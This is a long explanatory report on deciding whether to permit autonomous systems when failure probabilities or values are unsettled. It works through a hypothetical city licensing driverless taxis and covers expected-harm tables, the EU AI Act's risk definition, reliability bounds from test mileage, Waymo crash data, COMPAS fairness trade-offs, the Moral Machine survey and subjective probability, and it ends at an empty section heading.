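# Managing the risks of autonomous systems without reliable probabilities or agreed values

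## What a risk assessment calculates and what it must be given

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, weapons that choose their own targets, software that decides who gets a loan or a welfare payment, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by running code, sending messages or spending money. Any of these can hurt people, so someone, such as a city council, a ministry or the company itself, has to decide whether the system may operate, where, and under what restrictions.

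Engineers and regulators have a standard method for assessing risk. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, multiply the two, add up the results and decide whether the total is tolerable. The method works when they have usable probabilities and an agreed measure of harm. With autonomous systems they often lack one or both, and there are at least six proposals for what to do then. The first is to estimate the probabilities anyway. The second is to look for options that do acceptably under many different assumptions, and the third is to rule out the worst outcomes before weighing anything else. The fourth is to release the system in stages, so that mistakes stay small and reversible. Safety engineers tend to favor the fifth, which is to confine the system and require a written argument that it is safe. The sixth, for disagreements about values, is to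 use a decision procedure that the losing side can accept as fair.

### Hazard, probability and severity

A hazard is a source of danger, while risk also includes the chance that the danger turns into damage. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone but a much greater risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat than on a liner. Disaster planners also separate the hazard from exposure (who and what is within reach) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm), and Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025), in a chapter of *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*, apply this scheme to AI. Each part is a separate place to intervene. Nobody can stop an earthquake, but a government can keep housing off the fault line and strengthen the houses already there. With a driverless car, the company can repair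 the software, the city can limit the fleet to a few streets, and a lower speed limit can make collisions easier to survive.

For Kaplan and Garrick a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a table with one scenario to a row, and each row has a probability and a measure of damage. Most users then boil the table down to a single number, the expected harm:

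$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \times s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, $s_i$ is its severity, and the sum runs over every outcome on the list. The result is an average, roughly equal to the harm per decision if one faced the same choice many times.

### A city and its driverless taxis

Suppose a city has to decide whether to license a company's driverless taxis for the next ten years. It can grant a full licence, allow a small pilot, or refuse. The outcome of each option depends on the state of the world, meaning a way things might be that the city does not control. The cars may drive well, they may drive better than people in some conditions and worse in others, or they may all have the same hidden fault.

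The figures below are invented. "Prevented" is the number of people human drivers would have killed on the journeys that the taxis take over. "Caused" is the number of people who would have lived if the taxis had stayed off the road.

| | System is good | System is mixed | Hidden fleet-wide fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 110 prevented, 10 caused (net +100) | 60 prevented, 50 caused (net +10) | 50 prevented, 250 caused (net −200) |
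| Small pilot | 66 prevented, 6 caused (net +60) | 30 prevented, 25 caused (net +5) | 10 prevented, 40 caused (net −30) |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the three states have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the full licence saves an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 52 lives. The pilot averages 42 + 1 − 3 = 40, and refusal averages 0. The full licence has the highest average, so the city grants it.

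Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk and preferred "probability *and* consequence", because multiplying makes a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance look alike. For example, one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both have an expected harm of one death. They represented risk as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of that much or worse. In the taxi example, the full licence has a 30% chance of causing at least 50 deaths and a 10% chance of causing at least 250. The pilot has a 30% chance of causing at least 25 deaths and a 10% chance of causing at least 40. A council that sees only "52 against 40" would miss this difference, which some councillors would surely want to know about.

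People still use the single number because curves cannot always be ranked. Two curves can cross, so that one design is worse for small accidents and the other for large ones, and someone then has to decide how much each kind of accident matters relative to the other. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst could do this with a formula, but said that a great deal of information would be lost.

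### The risk matrix and the acceptance criterion

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a formula. The matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood up the side (rare, unlikely, likely) and bands of severity along the bottom (minor, serious, catastrophic). Each cell is coloured green for go ahead, amber for reduce the risk first, or red for stop. A committee can fill one in quickly without a statistician. Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes quantitative analysis, which computes both probabilities and consequences, from qualitative assessment, which generally results in adjectives, such as a "small" risk.

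Describing probabilities in words can hide differences that change the decision. Suppose the chance of a mixed system stays at 0.2. If the hidden fault has a 5% chance, the full licence beats the pilot by 67 to 44.5. If it has a 20% chance, the pilot wins by 31 to 22. The better option changes at about 16%, but a matrix whose "unlikely" band runs from 5% to 20% puts both cases in the same cell.

The colours also presuppose an acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk is tolerable, for whom, and in return for what. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a limit on harm makes no sense on its own, because no rational person would accept any risk except in return for something. In the taxi example, the expected number of deaths caused is 42 under the full licence, 13.2 under the pilot and zero under refusal, so a city that looked only at harm would always refuse, however good the cars were. Kaplan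 and Garrick added that a risk worth its benefit is still unacceptable if another option gives the same benefit with less risk. In their view, the acceptable risk is the one that comes with the best option, after comparing the costs, benefits and risks of each.

That is one criterion among several. It does not account for who gets the benefits and who bears the risk, which the words "for whom" are meant to cover. For example, a driverless taxi may kill a pedestrian who has never ridden in one.

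### How European law defines risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the same two quantities. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that harm will occur and its severity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that EU legislators left this definition unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

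The definition looks like the formula, but it leaves most of what the calculation needs unspecified. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines the definition's main terms one at a time and finds that each allows several readings.

The probability that one use of a system causes harm is usually tiny, while the probability that some use causes harm during the year may be high. If the taxis make 100 million trips in their ten years and kill ten people, the risk is one death per ten million trips, and at least one death over the decade is nearly certain. Both figures are correct, but a company would rather publish the per-trip figure. Events that have not happened yet pose a worse problem. An analyst who counts only observed frequencies will give them a probability of zero, so a company that collects little data can report little risk. Gasiola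 and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking", and worry about it because the Act leaves much of the assessment to the firms that make and use the systems.

The severity of different harms is hard to measure in a single unit. Money is the usual choice, but it suits damage to property much better than damage to free speech or the right to a fair trial. In its impact assessment of the Act, the Commission conceded that it could not put effects on fundamental rights into monetary terms. Courts sometimes do so anyway. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. They suggest ranking harms from low to very high without pricing them.

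Ranking harms is a reasonable way to compare them, but it does not supply what the formula needs, because multiplying a probability by a rank does not give a meaningful product. If minor, serious and catastrophic harms are scored 1, 2 and 3, a minor harm with probability 0.6 scores 0.6 and a catastrophe with probability 0.1 scores 0.3, so the minor harm seems to be the bigger risk. If the same ranks are scored 1, 10 and 100, the catastrophe scores 10 and the minor harm still scores 0.6, even though the order of severity has not changed. A risk matrix that multiplies its row number by its column number has the same defect.

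The word "combination" is the loosest of all. Gasiola and colleagues think the obvious reading, expected harm, fits the Act badly, because it would class an extreme but very improbable harm as minimal risk, whereas the Act bans some practices (live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions) however improbable the harm. On their reading, a regulator first sorts systems by how severe the harm could be, then considers probability, and then weighs the result against the system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. This is a scholarly interpretation, and by their account the Commission has never published a method for the calculation.

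The acceptance criterion is also open. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", and to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It does not set the acceptable level of risk or the thresholds. It also does not cover every autonomous system. Cars come under separate EU laws on vehicle approval, and Article 2 exempts AI in such products from most of the AI Act's direct duties. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

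### Two disputes over the same table

In the city example, even if everyone accepts the table of outcomes and the formula, they can still reach any of the three decisions.

People may disagree about the probabilities. The company's engineers think the cars are probably good and put the chance of a fault at one in ten. The council's consultant puts it at about three in ten, and a retired safety inspector who has seen similar cases puts it at six in ten.

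| Probability of good, mixed, fault | Full licence | Pilot | Refusal | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 52 | 40 | 0 | Full licence |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | −8 | 22 | 0 | Pilot |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −98 | −5 | 0 | Refusal |

None of the three is making an arithmetical mistake, and none of them values lives differently from the others. They differ about the cars.

People can also accept the engineers' probabilities but disagree about how to weigh the deaths. On those probabilities, the city can expect the full licence to prevent 94 deaths and cause 42, and the pilot to prevent 53.2 and cause 13.2. The calculation so far has treated each death caused as cancelling one death prevented, which many people would reject. They might hold that a city is responsible for the people killed by a machine it has licensed in a way that it is not for the crashes it failed to prevent. Or they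 might object that the people who die under the new arrangement are different from those who would have died under the old one, and that nobody asked them. They might therefore count each death caused as equal to three deaths prevented, or five.

| Each death caused counts as | Full licence | Pilot | Refusal | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death prevented | 52 | 40 | 0 | Full licence |
| 3 deaths prevented | −32 | 13.6 | 0 | Pilot |
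| 5 deaths prevented | −116 | −12.8 | 0 | Refusal |

Even a moderate view can change the decision. The pilot ranks above the full licence once a death caused counts for a little more than 1.4 deaths prevented, and refusal ranks above the pilot at about 4.

More data could settle only the first dispute, although the two tables look alike. A software audit, a few million kilometres of test driving or another city's crash records would help show how likely the fault is, and people who started far apart should move closer together as the evidence came in. It might not come in soon enough, because a hidden fault is hard to detect. Crash records can't show whether one death caused should count as much as one death prevented or as much as five. A survey could tell the council how many residents hold each view, but the council would still have to choose between them.

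### Risk, uncertainty and what lies beyond them

Economists usually trace the first kind of trouble to Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. A throw of a fair die is a risk, because the gambler knows every outcome and its odds. The number of people human drivers will kill in the city next year is close to a risk, because the police have decades of figures. The chance that a new fleet carries an undiscovered fault is an uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick, like others who treat a probability as a degree of belief, would reject this division and say that one can always put a number on an uncertainty.

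Andy Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010) builds a four-way table on Knight's distinction. One side covers knowledge of probabilities, and the other covers knowledge of the possible outcomes, including what they are and how people see them. This report adds the taxi cases to his four terms.

| | Outcomes clear and agreed | Outcomes unclear or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm grounds for probabilities** | Risk: test data support a 10% chance of the fault, and everyone counts deaths alike | Ambiguity: the 10% is sound, but residents weigh a death caused differently |
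| **No firm grounds for probabilities** | Uncertainty: the three states are the right ones, but nobody can defend a figure for the fault | Ignorance: the cars fail in a way that is on nobody's list |

"Ambiguity" is an awkward term because decision theorists use it for unknown probabilities, which are in the opposite corner of this table. "Value disagreement" is a clearer name for the part of Stirling's category that matters most here, which is disagreement about which outcomes count as harm, how heavily they count, or who may be made to bear them. His category also includes disagreement between experts who are answering different questions, such as "is this safe?" and "is this worse than what we have now?"

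Ignorance is the hardest of the four to do anything about. Stirling's examples are the chemicals that everybody thought were inert until they were found to be damaging the ozone layer, and the unexpected routes by which mad cow disease and related diseases spread. Neither danger appeared in the early risk assessments, so estimating the probabilities more carefully would not have helped. Kaplan and Garrick had already met this complaint in the 1970s, when critics of an American study of reactor accidents said they feared the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the same gap exists for every alternative, including building no reactors, and that an analyst can add a row called "other" to the table and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. The first point is a good answer to anyone who treats incompleteness as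 a reason to reject an option. The extra row is only a partial solution, because it also needs a severity, and it is hard to say how many people an unimagined accident would kill.

Stirling thinks risk assessment suits consumer products in normal use, road and airline safety statistics, and the spread of familiar diseases. But he objects that experts under political pressure treat the other three conditions as "risk" too. According to *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, he wrote in an earlier paper that risk assessment is irrational and unscientific when strong knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is missing.

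Stirling's best evidence comes from a field where one would expect the method to do well. He compiled 63 studies that compare energy technologies by the cost of their damage to health and the environment. Many of the studies gave narrow margins of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the overlapping ranges could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. This is strong evidence that a narrow range in a single study is a poor guide to how much anyone knows. It is weaker evidence about probabilities in particular, because Stirling does not separate disagreement over facts from disagreement over what to count as sources of the spread.

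Policy analysts also use the term deep uncertainty, for when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model of how causes lead to outcomes. One group of engineers may treat crashes as independent events that increase in proportion to the distance driven. Another may expect a bad software update to make every car fail in the same week. Each group can calculate confidently from its own model, but the council still faces deep uncertainty because it has no agreed way to choose between the models. Some definitions also include disagreement over how to value the outcomes. That disagreement is better treated separately because, as the taxi example shows, people can agree on every probability and still want different things.

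The standard method covers only one of Stirling's four cells, the one marked "risk". Rules exist for choosing without probabilities, but they are different methods and give different answers. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design*, Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022) draw nearly the same boundary using a grid of six cells, which covers three levels of knowledge, each with and without agreement on core values. They assign "classic" risk management only to the cell where analysts know the probabilities and the people affected share core values. The calculation that gave 52 against 40 belongs in that cell as long as the engineers can defend the figure of 0.1 and the residents agree that one death prevented makes up for one death caused.

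## Why autonomous systems leave probabilities and values unsettled

The engineers in the taxi example put the chance of a hidden fault at 0.1. They could try to support that figure by running the cars and counting failures. This works well for frequent, minor failures, but estimating the rate of deaths takes an enormous number of miles, and some kinds of harm cannot be estimated this way at all.

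### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has run $N$ times without a failure, and each run has the same unknown chance $p$ of failing, whatever happened on the others. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is large, a clean record would be remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the value of $p$ at which luck of that kind has a 5% chance. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, which gives

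$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a system completes 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. A system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The result doesn't show that the rate is zero, or even as low as 1 in 1,000.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, which is longer than the taxi licence lasts.

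That is the easy version of the test, because it assumes a perfect record and only has to show that the cars are no worse than people. A real fleet will kill someone eventually. If its true death rate matched the human one, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the fall to better vehicle design.

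Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. A city can therefore learn the cars' injury rate long before their death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and RAND later modelled when a government should allow the cars on the road anyway.

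### Why flight software is harder still

Aircraft engineers faced a worse form of this problem earlier. When Butler and Finelli wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* at NASA in the early 1990s, a typical requirement for critical software was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of about 114 years to produce one failure, which would still be a very poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

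One of two shortcuts Butler and Finelli examined is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance that one program failed on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% between the first fix and the sixth. Even if that trend continued all the way down, the program would need 23 fixes, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

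The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and take a majority vote of the versions' outputs. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that ordinary testing may not reveal this dependence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

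They concluded that the industry had to either accept a weaker requirement or give up on proving the strict one by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

Cars are an easier case. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one per 3.7 million hours, so the aircraft requirement is about 2,700 times stricter. Car companies can also put thousands of vehicles on the road at once.

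### What the mileage count leaves out

The 3/N bound assumes that every run has the same chance of failing and that failures are independent, but autonomous systems often violate both assumptions.

A company that updates its software every few weeks will never drive 275 million miles on one version. Most of the code carries over, so restarting the count from zero after each update would be too harsh, but somebody has to judge how much of the old record to credit to the new version. The surroundings matter too, since ten million miles in dry, sunny Phoenix are weak evidence of how a car will perform in a Boston snowstorm.

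Attackers are a worse problem because they can create rare situations deliberately. A car may ordinarily meet a particular misleading road sign once in a billion miles, but someone who discovers that the sign confuses the software can put up many copies. The chance of failure then depends on how hard people are looking for weaknesses, which past mileage does not measure.

A thousand taxis with the same software will make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time. Suppose the hidden fault appears only when the city's mobile network goes down. If each taxi has driven 100,000 miles and the network has never failed, none of the company's 100 million miles tested the fault. The engineers' estimate of 0.1 could therefore stay almost the same after years of excellent driving.

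Some harms are missing from the list, a condition Stirling calls ignorance. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), a paper from the car-parts company Bosch, Gansch and Adee think engineers can never fully exclude such surprises for cars on open roads. They consider monitoring cars after release a better way to find these surprises than any design measure.

For general-purpose AI, even listing the possible harms is hard. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati point out that people can adapt a large language model to tasks its makers never planned for, so nobody can list all its uses, let alone its misuses. Some misuse is foreseeable, such as tricking a code-writing model into producing malware, but Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to estimate its probability before large-scale release. They see similar difficulty in estimating how many people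 the model will affect and how easily it could harm them. With AI agents, it is also unclear which past tasks to count when estimating the chance of failure. An agent's record at booking flights is a poor guide to how it will behave when repairing a company's database, whereas one mile of city driving is a fair guide to the next. A catastrophe without precedent provides no past cases to count, so the only estimates available are expert forecasts.

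### What driverless fleets have shown so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, enough to answer some questions that looked unanswerable ten years ago.

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. It leaves out freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time.

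A fair comparison was difficult because the companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all the companies, they answered yes or maybe for 22% of 736 incidents. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

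Waymo's own researchers got similar results with other methods. Their peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. For the 270 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Waymo has an obvious interest in favorable numbers, but its figure for injuries is almost the same as the independent one. Earlier studies had put the overall crash rate 64% and 55% below the human rate, so software updates and new districts have not visibly worsened the record. It is now hard to doubt that Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver on the streets where they have been running.

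The evidence about deaths is much weaker. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of that result. Human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. By the 3/N rule, Waymo would need around 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher than this benchmark. (The benchmark differs from Kalra and Paddock's because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not deaths, and excludes freeways.) Waymo has now driven about twice that distance, in which human drivers would have had roughly six fatal crashes, so an independent count of its fatal crashes would be useful. The company's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't by itself show how Waymo compares on deaths.

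The evidence is also thinner when divided by city or type of crash. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, where the figure depends on two crashes. Only three crashes involved cyclists, and the interval runs from 62% fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in new cities or for other companies. Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi firm, had 41 comparable driverless crashes in the same data, but the researchers lacked the usable mileage needed to calculate a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

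Crash statistics also miss harms that don't involve a collision. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions Waymo cars that blocked emergency vehicles, drove past school buses and parked in bike lanes. If a stalled taxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, crash statistics won't include the death. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. But empty cars also add traffic, and Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

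Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, objects to relying on the net total at all. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, he says that negligent driving and risk transfer, the shifting of danger from one group to another, strongly affect whether people accept the cars. A fleet might halve deaths and still kill more cyclists than before. Researchers could find out whether this is happening by recording more miles, but that would not tell them whether it is acceptable.

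### Equal treatment in more than one sense

Software that makes decisions about people raises questions about values even when the data are excellent. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica, in *Machine Bias*, examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, against about 23% of the white ones. The program's maker replied that its scores were fair because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a score that meets the maker's standard of fairness usually fails ProPublica's.

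Suppose a program puts an electronic tag on every defendant it expects to reoffend. Its performance in any group depends on four quantities:

- the base rate $b$, the share of the group who reoffend
- the positive predictive value PPV, the share of tagged people who reoffend
- the false-negative rate FNR, the share of reoffenders the program fails to tag
- the false-positive rate FPR, the share of people who would not reoffend but get a tag anyway

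Simple counting ties them together. In a group of $n$ people, the program correctly tags $bn(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct tag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong tags by the $(1-b)n$ people who do not reoffend gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The program has the same positive predictive value (0.75) and the same false negative rate (0.4) for both groups.

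| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, tagged | 300 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, tagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a tag as a harmless person in group B. This difference follows from the base rates. No program can avoid such a difference while keeping the other two quantities equal across the groups, unless the base rates are the same or every tag is correct.

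The designer can equalise the false-positive rates by giving up something else. If the PPV stays at 0.75, the program can lower group A's rate to 5% only by tagging 15% of that group's reoffenders, while still tagging 60% of those in group B. Alternatively, the program could tag more harmless people in group B until that group's rate also reaches 20%. Only 43% of the tagged people in group B would then be reoffenders, and nobody in group A would be better off.

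Better prediction makes the conflict smaller. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.1, the false-positive rates fall to 4.7% and 1.2%, which many people would find more acceptable, although the ratio is still four to one. Better records might also change the base rates, because courts observe arrests rather than crimes, and police make more arrests in districts they patrol more heavily. But as long as the base rates differ and the program makes mistakes, someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up. A defendant who would not have reoffended has most reason to care about the false-positive rate. A judge wants a tag to indicate the same risk in each group, and future victims care most about the reoffenders the program fails to tag.

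### Asking the public who should die

One response to such disagreements is to ask people what they want. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports the largest attempt, an online survey called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied the number of people and their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Some scenarios had pets in place of people, and in some the car had to swerve to save one of the groups. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They could estimate how much each feature affected the choice because the scenarios varied at random.

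Overall, respondents preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences differed between countries, which fell into three broad clusters. Respondents in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young than those in a "Southern" cluster of mainly Latin American countries. Respondents in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. People from more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and people from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

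These figures are not a reliable guide to what people in each country think. Respondents chose to take part, and young, educated men were heavily over-represented. The format also forced respondents to choose between the two sides. When Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, also let people choose to treat both sides equally, most did so for characteristics such as sex and social status.

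A deeper objection is that driverless cars hardly ever face such a choice. The philosophers Nyholm and Smids (2016) note in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that such dilemmas specify exactly what will happen, while a car's designers have to work with risks and uncertainty. Awad and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume the car can tell who everyone is and who will die. An actual car has to decide how fast to pass a parked van when a child might run out from behind it, or how much room to give a cyclist when moving over brings it closer to oncoming traffic. It makes such decisions constantly, without information about anyone's income, and each one slightly changes somebody's risk.

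People would still disagree about ordinary driving, though the objection is right about the dilemmas. Suppose that giving cyclists more room would save four cyclists but lead to the deaths of three passengers over the ten years of the taxi licence. On a simple count of lives, giving the extra room is better. Some councillors would favour the cyclists even if the numbers were reversed, because the passengers chose to get into the taxi and the cyclists had no say. Others would say that a taxi company's first duty is to the people it carries. The Moral Machine included choices between passengers and pedestrians, but every death in them was certain, so the council cannot learn from the results how its residents would divide a small risk between the two groups.

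## Estimating the probabilities anyway

The city has to decide about the taxis long before they can drive enough miles to expose a rare fault. Many statisticians and risk analysts would tell the council to estimate the probability of such a fault anyway. In their view, a probability can express how strongly someone believes something, given what they know, and need not come from counting failures. This is called a subjective probability.

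In the discussion paper *Risk Analysis Foundations*, Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015) explain such numbers by comparing them to random draws. An engineer who gives the fault a probability of 0.1 is as unsure about it as she would be about drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. They contrast this with a frequentist probability, the fraction of times an event would happen if the same situation could be repeated forever. This city will license this fleet once, and the software either has the fault or does not, so the engineer's 0.1 describes her own knowledge.

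### What a bet can prove

If probabilities are only beliefs, it is not obvious why they should follow any rules. The best-known answer is the Dutch-book argument, named after a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Philosophers still dispute exactly what he meant to show, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked the argument out in full.

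Suppose a councillor is 51% confident that the fleet has the fault and also 51% confident that it does not. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the fault exists, and another 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.02. Exactly one ticket wins, so she gets back $1 and loses 2 cents whether or not the fault exists. (These figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) If her two confidence levels added up to 80% instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if they add up to exactly 100%.

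The same trick works against other mistakes. In *Dutch-Book Arguments* (1996), the philosopher David Christensen describes someone who is more confident that A is true than that either A or B is true. A councillor who thinks the fleet is more likely to be hacked than to suffer a fleet-wide failure of any kind has made this mistake, which is easy to make when the hacking story is vivid.

Under the argument, beliefs only have to be coherent, which means that they obey the rules of probability. The engineers give the fault a probability of 0.1, and the retired inspector gives it 0.6. Both are coherent as long as they give its absence 0.9 and 0.4 respectively. A salesman who is 99.9% sure that the cars are perfect can be coherent too. Christensen compares coherence with logical consistency, and a set of beliefs can be consistent even if every one of them is false.

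The argument also assumes that a belief is a price at which someone will both buy and sell. A cautious councillor might buy the ticket on the fault at 5 cents but refuse to sell it for less than 30. The bookmaker cannot trap her this way, so the argument does not show that she needs a single number. (Decision rules for people who only have a range are part of the next proposal.)

### The estimate behind an unexplained decision

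In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage started from conditions on a person's preferences instead of a bookmaker's bets. The conditions include being able to rank any two options and ranking them consistently. The most important is the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result when some event happens, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. If two licences differ only in what the taxis do in snow, the council should compare them by what happens in snow and ignore other days.

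Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if she had given a probability to every state of the world and a value to every outcome, then picked the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. This holds even if she has never thought of a number. If no set of probabilities and values fits her choices, she has broken at least one of the conditions.

A more practical argument is that a council that declines to name a probability still has to vote, and its vote usually implies one. If the chance of a mixed system stays at 0.2 and all deaths count alike, the full licence has the best average outcome when the chance of the fault is below 16%, the pilot is best between 16% and 54%, and refusal is best above that. A council that refuses "because nobody knows the risk" is therefore choosing as if the fault were more likely than not.

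The council may have a good reason, such as counting deaths caused by the taxis more heavily than deaths prevented, in which case refusal can make sense at a much lower probability. But unless it says so, residents can't tell whether it expects the cars to perform badly or gives extra weight to the deaths they cause, and they can't challenge either view. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, make a similar complaint about the testing of AI systems. Claims that a system is safe depend on assumptions about how it will behave and how well its safeguards will work. Testers often don't write those assumptions down, so nobody can check how far the claims extend.

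### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

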